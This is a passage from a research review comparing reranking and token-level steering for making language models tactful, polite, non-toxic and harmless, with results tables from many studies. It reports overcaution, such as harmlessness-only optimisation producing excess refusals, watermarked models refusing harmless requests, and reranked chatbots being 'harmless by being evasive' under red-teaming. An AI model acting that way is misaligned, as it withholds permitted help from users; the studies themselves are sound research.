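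*From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) compared steering and prompting more directly, in simulated negotiations. Steering the whole network had much the same effect as a prompt on four of six features of the dialogue. Steering only selected layers led to different rates of apologies and indirect requests than prompting did. Neither approach significantly changed how often the parties reached a deal or at what price.

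An operator can also vary the steering strength from one turn to the next. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) made a character in a dialogue warmer or cooler by changing a single neuron. Over 24 planned changes of mood, three raters saw the character change as intended 18 to 21 times, compared with 7 to 9 times for a random neuron. The unsteered character was already enthusiastic in every reply, so the warm setting added little and the useful effect was to make the character cooler.

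That kind of control could restrain a chatbot that praises every speech, but a fixed vector has the same strength whether the speech is good or bad. If the operator sets it high enough to bring out criticism of the fourteen-minute speech, the chatbot may also find fault with a six-minute speech that needs no changes.

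## Which approach has done better in direct comparisons?

A fair test would give both approaches the same base model, the same scorer and about the same amount of computation, and would have people judge the replies. Each of the main published comparisons falls short on at least one of these points, and which approach does better depends on the task. Choosing among candidate replies did much better at avoiding toxic text, while changing word probabilities did much better at staying on topic and refusing harmful requests. The two were about even on sentiment.

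### Sentiment and topic

In 2019, Dathathri and colleagues compared plain GPT-2 (345 million parameters) with three alternatives: reranking ordinary passages, guiding a single passage with PPLM's gradients, and doing both. The same attribute model supplied the gradients and the ranking scores, so a difference between reranking and guidance can't be due to different attribute models.

Three annotators compared each pair of passages and chose the one that better fitted the target, or answered "both" or "neither". The majority answer counted. The annotators also rated each passage's fluency from 1 to 5.

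| Version | On topic | Fluency, topic test | Right sentiment | Fluency, sentiment test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Guidance only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Guidance did far better than reranking on topics. On sentiment, reranking did as well as guidance without reducing fluency, while guidance lowered it by about three quarters of a point. The two also worked well together, since reranking added 34 percentage points to guided passages but only 22 to ordinary ones.

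Dathathri and colleagues say reranking works for sentiment because GPT-2 often writes passages with the target sentiment, such as negative ones, even without steering. Their separate results for each sentiment complicate this explanation, since reranking also helped with positive passages, which plain GPT-2 rarely wrote. It raised the success rate from 35% to 55% for negative sentiment and from 4% to 28% for positive.

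If 3.7% of passages are positive, the coverage formula for best-of-N gives about a 31% chance that ten samples include at least one, so reranking seems to have found most of the positive passages available. For negative passages, the formula gives 99%. Reranking fell short of that either because the scorer often passed over a suitable passage or because GPT-2 wrote negative passages mainly after certain openings.

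The topic test was also harder for reranking, because the program kept the best three of ten passages, whereas for sentiment it kept only the best one. This difference may explain some of guidance's lead on topics. Reranking raised the share of passages about politics, which plain GPT-2 already wrote about 20% of the time, to 36%. It raised the share about military matters only from 4% to 5%.

A smaller test used clickbait, which is closer to manners than a topic is because it is a style of writing. Plain GPT-2 matched the target style 36% of the time, compared with 33% for guidance alone and 49% for reranking alone. Using guidance and reranking together raised the figure to 61%. Guidance may have made the passages more varied, which would have helped reranking even though a typical guided passage was no better.

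Dathathri and colleagues also tried changing the probabilities directly instead of through the activations. To control sentiment, they multiplied each token's probability by the attribute model's estimate. A separate classifier trained on film reviews found the right sentiment in 52% of the passages, the same as for plain GPT-2, compared with 62% for reranking, 64% for guidance and 79% for both together. The attribute model was trained on complete sentences, which may explain why it helped little with unfinished ones.

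To steer passages toward a topic, the word-probability method made each listed word 11 times as likely before rescaling, which is a logit bonus of about 2.4. The resulting passages were on topic 36% of the time, compared with 48% for guidance with reranking in the same set of comparisons.

The human scores depend partly on what each passage was compared with. Guidance with reranking scored 74% for sentiment in the main test but 61% against the strict logit method, so small differences between the scores mean little. The methods also used different amounts of computation, because reranking generated ten passages while guidance generated one and recomputed the activations several times per token.

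### Toxicity

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, compared PPLM with a filter on a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They defined toxic language as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. The filter generated up to four continuations and stopped at the first with a toxicity score below 0.01. If none passed, it returned the one with the lowest score, so it worked like best-of-4 with an early stop.

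They generated 25 continuations for each prompt. The table gives the share of prompts for which Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, rated at least one continuation toxic.

| Method | Toxic prompts, 20 tokens | Non-toxic prompts, 20 tokens | Toxic prompts, up to 100 tokens | Non-toxic prompts, up to 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 87% | 44% | 86% | 37% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% | 80% | 22% |
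| Filter | 31% | 5% | 29% | 2% |
| Both | 23% | 3% | 30% | 2% |

The filter did far better than PPLM, and adding PPLM to it did not improve results further with longer continuations. The filter also needed fewer attempts, generating at most four continuations, while PPLM updated the activations 15 times for each token.

Some of the filter's lead may come from a better scorer rather than from choosing among finished texts. The filter used BERT, a complete language model fine-tuned on online comments, while PPLM's scorer was a single layer of weights on top of the model it was steering.

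For each method, at least three human annotators also read each of 300 continuations and judged whether it added to the toxicity of the prompt. They too found that every method reduced toxicity, and their average ratings fell roughly as the classifier's did. The filter's large lead over PPLM is therefore probably real.

Small differences between the best methods, such as the gap between 5% and 3% in the table, could come from the classifier's mistakes. After strong measures against toxicity, Perspective API still scored some continuations above 0.75, but annotators judged most of these harmless.

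Annotators found 98% of the text comprehensible with either method and rated PPLM's output slightly more consistent with the prompt than the filter's. But Welbl and colleagues had removed PPLM's most repetitive passages before the annotators saw them, so these ratings can't show how often guidance damaged the text.

### Harmlessness and helpfulness

*DeAL* (2024) compared reranking with lookahead, which drafts a continuation for each likely token before choosing one. The base model was MPT-7B-instruct, an early open model with 7 billion parameters. Both methods used the same small reward models, trained on people's judgments of harmlessness, helpfulness or both. The table shows the share of replies that people labelled harmless or helpful.

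| Method | Harmful questions: harmless | Mixed requests: harmless | Ordinary requests: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Safety prompt | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Reranking for harmlessness | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Reranking for helpfulness | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Lookahead for harmlessness | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Lookahead for helpfulness | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Lookahead, joint reward | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

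On harmful questions, lookahead for harmlessness made every reply harmless, while reranking did no better than the base model. On ordinary requests, the same lookahead cut helpfulness from the base model's 0.33 to 0.23. A refusal is harmless whatever the question, so optimizing for harmlessness alone can produce too many refusals. Similarly, lookahead with a scorer that rewards only gentleness could produce a reply about the wedding speech that avoids the question of length.

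The joint reward largely solved this problem, scoring 0.67 on helpfulness with no loss on harmful questions. Adding the two separate rewards with equal weights worked less well, giving 0.77 on harmful questions and 0.48 on helpfulness. The joint reward was trained on both kinds of judgment, so it may have learned when each one matters, which a fixed sum cannot do. *DeAL* gives no result for reranking with the joint reward, so lookahead's best scores cannot be compared directly with reranking.

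Reranking was also at a disadvantage because its candidates came from beam search, which keeps the most probable partial replies at each step and extends them. Such candidates often differ by only a few words. If all of them start to answer a harmful question, reranking has no refusal to choose. Ordinary sampling, which best-of-N typically uses, would probably have offered more variety, so the result is weak evidence about how well best-of-N works.

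Beam search may account for most of the gain from reranking. Choosing replies for harmlessness raised helpfulness from 0.33 to 0.53, almost as much as choosing for helpfulness did. That would be unlikely if the reward models determined the choice, so the improvement probably came from the higher-probability wording that beam search finds.

The test also seems to have been small. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/30, after rounding, which suggests about 30 prompts per column. If so, the difference between 0.43 and 0.40 is one reply, while the difference between 1.00 and 0.40 is 18 replies.

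With a smaller model, Dolly-v2-3B, *DeAL* compared lookahead with reinforcement learning on the same joint reward. On harmful questions, 83% of replies were harmless with lookahead and 80% with reinforcement learning. On ordinary requests, 53% of replies were helpful with lookahead and 70% with reinforcement learning. When the two methods were combined, 93% of replies to harmful questions were harmless and 70% of replies to ordinary requests were helpful.

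Chittepu and colleagues found reranking ahead in 2026, using the small Llama model on which they also tested CD-Q, ARGS and PARGS. They combined a helpfulness score $r$ and a harm score $c$ into one:

$$r_\lambda(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, c(x, y)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the amount of helpfulness that offsets one unit of harm. The program uses a small set of prompts to choose $\lambda$ so that average harm meets a chosen limit. Under the tilted distribution, average harm never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so the program can find the right value by repeatedly halving the search range.

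For feedback on a speech, $r$ could measure how useful the criticism is and $c$ how much it hurts. If the replies hurt too much on average, the program raises $\lambda$.

Best-of-N balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other methods that act during generation or select afterwards, and it came close to models fine-tuned for the purpose. The design may have favoured it, because the program calculates $\lambda$ for the tilted distribution over complete replies. Token-level methods only approximate that distribution, so $\lambda$ may be slightly wrong for them.

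The two studies don't contradict each other. *DeAL* scored drafts of what would follow each token and gave its reranker poor candidates, while Chittepu and colleagues compared best-of-N with methods that score unfinished text. GGRO, the method that intervenes where the model is uncertain, also beat best-of-64 on harmful requests but only matched it in ordinary conversation. Early intervention seems to help most when the base model's usual opening leads to an unacceptable reply, because there are then few acceptable finished replies to choose from.

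### Casual conversation

Das and Srihari (2024) report the comparison closest to everyday manners in *Improving Dialog Safety using Socially Aware Contrastive Learning*. They fine-tuned T5-base, a model with only 220 million parameters, first on constructive responses to objectionable remarks and then on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about emotional experiences. To test logit manipulation, they added DExperts to this model, with an expert and an anti-expert trained on replies from opposite ends of a scale of social acceptability.

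They also tested contrastive decoding, a related method that here used the fine-tuned model as the expert. Their own system was trained differently, with deliberately antisocial replies as bad examples, and it reranked candidates from beam search. A classifier sorted the replies into a casual category, which needs no caution, and four categories of concern. The table gives the percentage in each category of concern.

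| System | Needs intervention | Needs caution | Probably needs caution | Possibly needs caution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 6.5 | 7.8 | 9.3 | 11.3 | 34.9 |
| With DExperts | 2.6 | 5.3 | 10.3 | 14.2 | 32.4 |
| With contrastive decoding | 1.8 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 13.8 | 30.6 |
| Own system, no reranking at inference | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 14.0 |
| Own system, full | 0.9 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 13.7 |

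DExperts cut the share of replies needing intervention by more than half, but the total share of problematic replies fell by only 2.5 points because milder problems became more common. It had a smaller effect in a separate test on conversations that began with an objectionable remark, reducing the share of replies needing intervention from 33.1% to 28.7%.

Reranking had a similar effect in Das and Srihari's system. It halved the share of replies needing intervention, from 1.8% to 0.9%, but hardly changed the total. The large drop from about 35% to 14% came from the different training. Because DExperts and reranking were applied to different models, their figures don't show which is better.

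One published example shows a problem the categories can miss. Someone says that on the way to work, the driver in the next car opened the door and threw up everywhere. The fine-tuned model answered, "You should be so mad at them", and DExperts answered, "You should be so angry with the driver." The full system answered, "Oh no, I'm sorry to hear that. What did you do?" The DExperts reply contains no insult or threat, but it tells the person to be angry with someone who is ill.

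The system chose the candidate reply $y$ to the conversation $H$ with the highest value of

$$\alpha\, s(y)\, \cos(z_H, z_y) + (1 - \alpha)\, P(y \mid H)$$

Here $s(y)$ is the classifier's probability that the reply is socially acceptable. The cosine measures the similarity between the network's representations of the conversation and the reply, and $P(y \mid H)$ is the model's probability of writing the reply. The best value of $\alpha$ was 0.4.

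The last term in this formula has almost no influence. If each token in a ten-token reply has a probability of 50%, the whole reply has a probability of about 0.001, while the first term can reach 0.4. The choice of reply therefore depended almost entirely on the classifier and the similarity measure, without the fluency check that the formula seems to provide.

The reranking test may also have changed more than the choice of reply. When Das and Srihari removed reranking, perplexity rose from 7.37 to 7.77, even though perplexity normally depends on the model and not on how a program selects its output. It did not change when they added DExperts.

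The classifier is a further problem because it both ranked the candidates and graded the results. A system that chooses replies the classifier rates highly will naturally score well. Das and Srihari measured the classifier's agreement with a human annotator on 100 replies from each of four other models, not on the replies in the table, and found a kappa of 0.48 to 0.67 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A difference of 0.9 points is hard to trust at that level of agreement.

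People compared the full system, which did best in the table, with other chatbots but not with DExperts. They found GPT-4, a larger model with only a prompt and no special steering, more respectful in 79% of comparisons and the full system more respectful in 8%. The gap was much smaller on social responsibility, where they preferred GPT-4 in 34% of comparisons and the full system in 29%.

### Newer models

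No comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested both approaches on tact, politeness or local custom with an instruction-tuned model. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) used best-of-N on simulated social tasks to check its reward models, but did not compare it with a token-level method. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026), which steers individual neurons, describes politeness steering as "scarcely explored in previous papers" and reports politeness results only for its own method.

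The closest recent test concerns personal style. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct try to write what a particular user would have written, on nine datasets that included answers to questions and explanations of recommendations. They measured success by ROUGE-L, which counts the words that the model's text shares, in the same order, with the user's actual text.

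Their scorer is a small network that reads the base model's internal representations of the request, the user's history and the reply. It learned to predict ROUGE-L from many candidate replies to each request. Ma and colleagues then used the same scorer in two ways. In best-of-N, it ranked finished replies. In guided generation, it changed the logits $\ell$ wherever the model was uncertain about the next token:

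$$\ell' = \ell + \alpha\, W g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the model's current internal representation. The model uses the matrix $W$ to turn that representation into logits, so $Wg$ gives each token a bonus or penalty. The strength $\alpha$ grows with the model's uncertainty.

Guided generation, which wrote only one reply, achieved less than half of the improvement that best-of-N achieved by choosing from a pool of finished replies. Because both methods used the same model and scorer, this is the clearest recent evidence in favour of reranking. However, the comparison did not hold compute equal, and guided generation was at a disadvantage because the scorer had learned only from complete replies.

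Reranking also depended heavily on its scorer in this experiment. When Ma and colleagues picked each reply by its true ROUGE-L score, results kept improving as the pool grew, so the pool contained suitable replies. Four reward models trained on general preferences, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, failed to select them, and results stopped improving almost immediately. The small scorer, with at most 30 million parameters, beat all four on every dataset.

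A group's customs could pose the same problem, since a general reward model may not reflect that a particular circle of friends responds to bad news with practical help. However, ROUGE-L would be a poor measure of tact because it measures how many words two texts share in the same order. "The speech is lovely, but it is too long" and "The speech is lovely, and it is not too long" share most of their words in the same order, though only the first suggests that the speech should be cut.

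## Where does changing word probabilities fail in subtle situations?

Social norms govern what a reply does to people, such as comforting, criticising or insulting them. That effect depends on the conversation and the rest of the reply as well as on individual words. "Yes, definitely" encourages someone who asks whether their wedding speech is good, but insults a third person when it answers "Isn't the groom's brother an idiot?" Logit manipulation changes how likely each word is, so it can produce the intended wording in a reply that still breaks the norm. An and colleagues, who built SWAI, describe the properties they steer as "not what a model writes about, but how it writes".

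Most methods that change word probabilities calculate each token's bonus from less information than a judgment of tact needs, and a bonus can only be as good as the information behind it. Working token by token doesn't itself rule out tact, because with an exact value function, token bonuses reproduce the best possible distribution over whole replies.

| Source of the bonus | What it depends on | Can "Yes" get a different bonus after each question? |
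|---|---|---|
| Word list | The token itself | No |
| Expert and anti-expert | The reply so far | Only if both models also receive the conversation |
| Value function | The conversation and the reply so far | Yes, if its training covered such cases |

### Steering toward the words of a rule

Kim, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *GrounDial*, tried to make a chatbot follow explicit social norms without retraining it. They wrote each norm as a rule of thumb, a one-sentence statement such as "You shouldn't give your kids dangerous things." Their 6,868 rules came from ProsocialDialog, a collection of conversations about problematic behaviour in which annotators had attached a rule to each conversation. The method has three steps:

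1. A sentence encoder, which turns sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, compares the user's message with every rule. The program keeps the three closest rules.
2. The program places these rules in front of the user's message in the prompt.
3. Before each token, the program pushes the model's next-token probabilities toward the words of the rules.

The third step is a form of logit manipulation. Its target $\pi^*$ gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary one of two values:

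$$\pi^*(v) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v \text{ appears in the rule} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This target stays the same throughout the reply and does not depend on word order. For the rule "It's wrong to torture animals", it gives "torture" the same weight as "wrong". Adding "not" to the rule would reverse its meaning but change only one entry in the target.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot. The safety score in the table is the share of replies rated safe, averaged over three classifiers. The agreement score is the share of replies that another classifier judged to agree with the annotators' rule.

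| Version | Safety | Agreement with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified BlenderBot | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Fine-tuned on ProsocialDialog | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Retrieved rules, prompt only | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Retrieved rules, token steering only | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Retrieved rules, both | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Annotators' rule, prompt only | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Annotators' rule, token steering only | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Annotators' rule, both | 0.78 | 0.50 |

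Token steering alone made the replies much safer but only slightly more likely to agree with the rule. One published example suggests why. A user planned to give a baby a green rattlesnake to play with. With token steering alone, BlenderBot asked, "Is that a pet?" and then whether the snake was a baby or an adult. This reply neither approves of the plan nor tries to stop it. Kim and colleagues point out that a neutral or even irrelevant reply can still earn a high safety score.

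The prompt alone also failed in this case, producing "That sounds like a good idea. I hope it doesn't bite your baby." Only combining the prompt with steering produced an objection, which included "It's not safe for them to play around like that." Kim and colleagues conclude that the prompt and steering complement each other, and the scores with retrieved rules partly support this. Replies from the combination were safer than those from the prompt alone and agreed with the rule more often than those from steering alone.

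The results with the annotators' rule are less favourable to token steering. Replacing the retrieved rules with the annotators' rule raised agreement from 0.46 to 0.56 with prompting alone, but made no difference with steering alone. If steering conveyed what a rule meant, a more accurate rule should have helped. Adding steering to the prompt also lowered agreement from 0.56 to 0.50.

The combined method also produced some strange replies. When one user admitted to chopping up live pigs at a deli, BlenderBot replied, "I think you are wrong. I am sorry for your loss", and then told the user not to "tortue" animals. Condolences don't suit a confession of cruelty. When another user described self-harm, the reply included "please Don;t hurt yourself! You can do it!" Here "You can do it!" is dangerously ambiguous because it could be read as encouraging self-harm.

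These misspellings probably occur because the steering works on tokens, so it can insert part of a word from the rule in the wrong place. Kim and colleagues expect that a better steering design would reduce them.

No people rated the replies in this experiment, and BlenderBot is small and old. Kim and colleagues intended the steering for models too weak to follow a rule in the prompt. A current chatbot would probably object to the rattlesnake without steering.

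### Polite words in an unkind reply

A made-up reply to the person with the wedding speech shows how polite wording can hide an unkind message: "Thank you for sharing this! Could you please ask someone else to give the toast?" A bonus for polite words like "thank you", "could" and "please" would make this reply more likely, even though it means the person shouldn't speak at the wedding, much as the bonus for "lovely" made flattery more likely.

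In *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, Niu and Bansal (2018) trained a classifier to rate politeness from 0 to 1 and applied it to film dialogue. It scored "oh, well, excuse me all to hell" at 0.02, although a word list would probably reward "excuse me". Reading the whole sentence seems to have helped, but the classifier also gave 0.03 to "excuse me, does that flask belong to this man?", which is an ordinary polite question.

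Kind words can also be too strong for the situation. In an activation-steering example from *From Passive to Persuasive*, a model steered toward empathy wrote, "You have grown up into such an amazing person," in a casual exchange about who was going sledding. The paper concludes that a fixed steering vector "encodes behavioral direction without behavioral appropriateness". A fixed token bonus has the same weakness.

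The same study also provides evidence that a fixed push toward empathy can improve the average reply, even though it sometimes fails. Three annotators rated replies in emotional conversations from 1 to 5 for content, fit with the conversation, emotional tone and naturalness. Steering at selected positions in the network raised the average score from 2.54 to 3.53, compared with 2.76 for steering the whole network and 2.20 for a prompt. Each version had between 10 and 46 rated replies, so the exact differences are uncertain.

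### Agreement in clean language

A reply can agree with an offensive remark without containing any offensive words. Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Just Say No* by adding replies from two language models, DialoGPT and GPT-3, to 2,000 Reddit threads. Five crowdworkers per thread marked which comments were offensive and whether each reply agreed with earlier comments. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. Reddit users showed the same pattern more strongly, agreeing with 42% of offensive comments and 13% of safe ones.

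DialoGPT's developers left threads with offensive phrases out of its training data, but crowdworkers still marked 179 of its 2,000 replies as offensive. Only six of those 179 contained anything from a list of 378 offensive words and phrases, so banning everything on the list would have missed the other 173.

Baheti and colleagues also had annotators compare several chatbots on 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment. Blender, a larger version of the chatbot in the *GrounDial* experiment, gave the fewest offensive replies (13.6%, compared with 26.0% for DialoGPT) but agreed with the offensive comment most often (26.0%, compared with 21.2%). Many of its replies began with phrases such as "I know right?" In a thread insulting a man called Blake, it wrote, "I hope he gets what's coming to him." This reply expresses a wish for someone to be harmed, using only words that are harmless by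 themselves.

Making replies less offensive can increase agreement with offensive comments. When Baheti and colleagues fine-tuned DialoGPT on safe replies, the share that a classifier rated offensive fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, but the share that agreed with the offensive comment rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. Fine-tuning on replies that were both safe and neutral reduced agreement to 9.0%, with 18.2% rated offensive. These experiments changed the model's training, not its logits, but a token bonus for clean language also does not account for agreement. In Das and Srihari's test on casual conversation, DExperts reduced serious problems, but milder ones became more common.

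A developer can steer agreement directly instead. *From Black Box to Controller* treats agreement and politeness as separate targets, and reports that steering a GPT model's neurons toward disagreement could reverse its position partway through a sentence. The developer must still decide when the chatbot should disagree, because a chatbot that disagreed with everyone would also contradict the person who rightly thinks their speech is too long.

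### Blocking words that sympathy needs

A penalty on unpleasant words can remove words needed for a kind reply. Niu and Bansal's classifier gave "they were in a car accident" a politeness score of 0.10, which puts a plain statement of bad news among the rudest sentences. Steering a reply with this classifier could make the model less likely to mention the accident.

In a constructed example, someone explains that they missed a deadline because their parents were in a car accident. The chatbot has written "I'm so sorry about the", and the program lowers the logit of "accident" by 3.

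| Next word | Probability without the penalty | Probability with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| accident | 80% | 17% |
| news | 15% | 63% |
| deadline | 5% | 21% |

With the penalty, the chatbot will most likely produce a vaguer but acceptable sentence. About one time in five, though, it says it is sorry about the deadline, which sounds as if it cares more about the work than about the parents. The penalty has made an insensitive reply four times as likely.

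Blocking words can also make it harder for a reply to object to something. A list of violent words would probably block "torture", which is useful for telling someone not to torture animals. *GrounDial* has the opposite problem, because its target makes "torture" more likely whether the reply condemns torture or approves of it.

### How much does context help?

A method that takes the conversation into account can avoid some of these failures. It could lower the probability of "I know right?" after an insult but not after a complaint about the weather. This case is fairly easy because those words already express agreement. A reply that opens with "It's long" is harder to judge, because whether the criticism is kind depends on the rest of the reply.

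Niu and Bansal's main experiment offers indirect evidence on how much context matters. They built three polite chatbots using the same politeness classifier. The first, called Fusion, changed probabilities during generation by averaging those of a dialogue model and a model trained only on polite sentences:

$$P'(v) = 0.5\, P_{dialogue}(v) + 0.5\, P_{polite}(v)$$

Half of each token's probability came from the polite model, which didn't receive the conversation as input. The other two chatbots learned politeness during training, with the conversation as input. One learned from labels specifying how polite each reply should be, and the other by reinforcement learning with the classifier's score as the reward. Two people rated each chatbot's replies to 300 film dialogues on a scale of 1 to 5.

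| Chatbot | Politeness | Dialogue quality |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.11 | 3.42 |
| Fusion | 3.23 | 3.05 |
| Trained with labels | 3.63 | 3.39 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 3.50 | 3.54 |

Fusion's gain in politeness was not statistically significant, and its replies fitted the conversation less well. When someone said "pretty song", it answered "you're a good man", and it gave almost the same answer to a description of a stranger's smile. Both trained chatbots became more polite without a significant loss of quality. The comparison can't isolate the effect of context, because the trained chatbots also differed from Fusion in how they learned politeness. But it shows that the classifier was good enough to support a better result than Fusion's.

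But context doesn't guarantee a good judgment. Baheti and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise when one comment agreed with another. The best one read the whole thread, yet its F1 score for agreement was only 0.46, even for neighbouring comments. (F1 combines the share of real cases a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) A classifier that read only the two comments scored 0.30, though some of the difference may come from the better classifier's earlier training on Reddit conversations.

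Those classifiers judged finished comments, which is easier than judging unfinished replies, as a value function must. Mudgal and colleagues' value functions were only moderately accurate even on finished replies. Adding context therefore removes one reason token steering fails, but it doesn't make steering toward tact reliable.

### Side effects of broad shifts

Changing the probabilities of many words can also affect behaviour that the developer didn't intend to affect. Watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in generated text so that software can identify it later, is a useful test of this. One scheme, KGW, uses the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens in a way that looks random and is unrelated to what the words mean. It then adds a fixed bonus to the logits of the green tokens.

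Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, point out that words a refusal needs, such as "report" or "dangerous", may end up red. Their published examples use a bonus of 2, with a quarter of the vocabulary green. To see what that can do, suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with "I", which leads to a refusal, 90% of the time and with "To", which leads to instructions, 10% of the time.

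| Colours of the two tokens | How often this happens | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| "I" red, "To" green | 19% | 55% |
| "I" green, "To" red | 19% | 99% |
| Both the same colour | 63% | 90% |

A bonus unrelated to safety can make a model refuse harmful requests less often and harmless ones more often. On average, the chance of refusing a harmful request drops from 90% to 85%, because the probability of an already likely token can fall further than it can rise. The reverse holds for an unlikely token, so a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a harmless request rises to 15%.

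In Verma and colleagues' experiments, the direction of the change depended on the model. With the KGW watermark, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B gave more unsafe answers but wrongly refused harmless requests about as often as before. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers but refused more harmless requests, including ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Larger models also changed. Qwen2.5 14B became too cautious, while Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 27B became less safe.

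Watermarking also affected ordinary manners. When someone asked for insults about a person with wide feet, the unwatermarked Llama model replied, "I cannot generate insults," while the watermarked version began, "You poor, ignorant, foolish thing."

These results don't show that a politeness bonus would do the same damage, because it would favour words for their politeness rather than arbitrarily. A second watermark, which controls the random choice of tokens instead of adding a bonus, also made some models less safe, so logit shifts may not be the only cause. Both findings give developers reason to check how a steered model handles harmful and harmless requests, even if they only wanted to change its tone.

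Verma and colleagues largely repaired the damage with best-of-N, using a reward model and only two to four watermarked replies. With four samples, every model was about as truthful as its unwatermarked version or more so, and unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals generally fell. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the watermark lowers the average reward by $\varepsilon$, the expected change from the unwatermarked model is at least

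$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi \log 2}} \sqrt{\log N} - \varepsilon$$

The first term is about $0.56\sigma$ for two samples and $0.80\sigma$ for four. Two samples are therefore enough to restore the average reward if the watermark lowered it by at most about half a standard deviation.

When Verma and colleagues instead picked the reply with the lowest perplexity, the KGW-watermarked Llama model's reward did not improve, because a fluent reply can still be unsafe or rude. The comparison also gave the watermarked model several attempts and the unwatermarked model only one. Selection therefore made up for the damage without removing its cause. With the same number of samples, the unwatermarked model would probably have done even better.

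## Where does choosing among candidates fail in subtle situations?

Choosing among candidates fails when the base model writes no suitable reply, or when the scorer ranks an unsuitable one first. Because the scorer judges whole replies, it can distinguish "It's lovely, but too long" from "It's lovely! Don't change a word", which raising the probability of kind words cannot do.

### When no candidate is tactful

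Abulimiti, Clavel and Cassell (2023), in *How About Kind of Generating Hedges using End-to-End Neural Models?*, tested reranking on hedging, or softening a statement with phrases such as "I think" or "you could". Their data came from 60 hours of face-to-face sessions in which 24 American teenagers taught each other algebra. About one turn in seven contained a hedge, often to spare a struggling partner embarrassment.

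They trained three small language models on these conversations. At each point in a test conversation, the program then did the following:

1. It generated 50 candidate turns and ordered them by the probability the model gave them.
2. A classifier labelled each candidate as hedged or not hedged.
3. The program sent the most probable candidate with the wanted label. If no candidate had that label, it sent the most probable one overall.

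The target label was what the real tutor had done at that point. The table gives F1 scores, based on human annotation, for how well the output matched that label.

| Model | Without reranking | With reranking |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| BART | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| DialoGPT | 0.41 | 0.64 |

The test set contained equal numbers of hedged and unhedged turns, so random guessing would score about 0.5. Training alone had therefore taught the models almost nothing about when to hedge. Reranking didn't solve that problem, because the program copied the real tutor's decision about whether to hedge. The experiment shows that reranking can produce a hedge when told to, but a chatbot would also have to decide when to hedge.

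Of the remaining errors, 86.7% were missing hedges. In 84.7% of these cases, Abulimiti and colleagues found that none of the coherent candidates contained a hedge. Their counts imply that this happened at roughly three in ten of the points where the real tutor had hedged. In one example, a student who had run out of ideas said "I dont know". The real tutor gently suggested the next step, beginning with "Well". The program's reply was "What do you think we should do, what's the next step". That question fits the conversation but puts more pressure on a student who is already stuck.

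Abulimiti and colleagues conclude that the models favor coherence over the social goal. Beam search may also have contributed to the errors. The program used it to generate candidates, as *DeAL* did, so many of the 50 were probably near-copies of one another. If they had been independent samples, each with a one-in-seven chance of containing a hedge, almost every pool would have included one. Ordinary sampling might therefore have prevented many of these errors.

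Most of the missing hedges came at medium rapport (130 cases) and low rapport (75), with only 13 at high rapport. Low rapport seems to have had more than high rapport because it gave the program more opportunities to fail. Abulimiti and colleagues point out that tutors also hedged more at low rapport (264 hedges, compared with 42 at high rapport). That is about the same ratio as the missing hedges, so the program seems to have failed about equally often at both levels, even though people who don't know each other well have more reason to be careful.

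A current chatbot may have the opposite problem, too few direct replies to choose from. When Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o on requests for personal advice, it used indirect language in 98% of its replies, compared with 20% for people. At that rate, a pool of 16 candidates would usually contain no direct reply. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be more direct.

### When the safest candidate is evasive

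A scorer that penalises harm can favour replies that say very little. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked 324 crowdworkers to make Anthropic's chatbots say harmful things. One version generated 16 replies at each turn, ranked them for harmlessness and showed the crowdworker the best two. At all three model sizes, it was harder to attack than every other version, including one trained by reinforcement learning with the same scorer. However, Ganguli and colleagues observed that it tended "to be harmless by being evasive".

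They had trained the scorer to predict helpfulness as well as harmlessness, but this did not prevent the evasive replies. They do not report how often these occurred, and the crowdworkers were deliberately provoking the chatbot, which makes refusal more appropriate than in ordinary conversation. The observation is therefore a reason for caution about reranking for harmlessness, but it does not show how evasive a reranked chatbot would be about a wedding speech.

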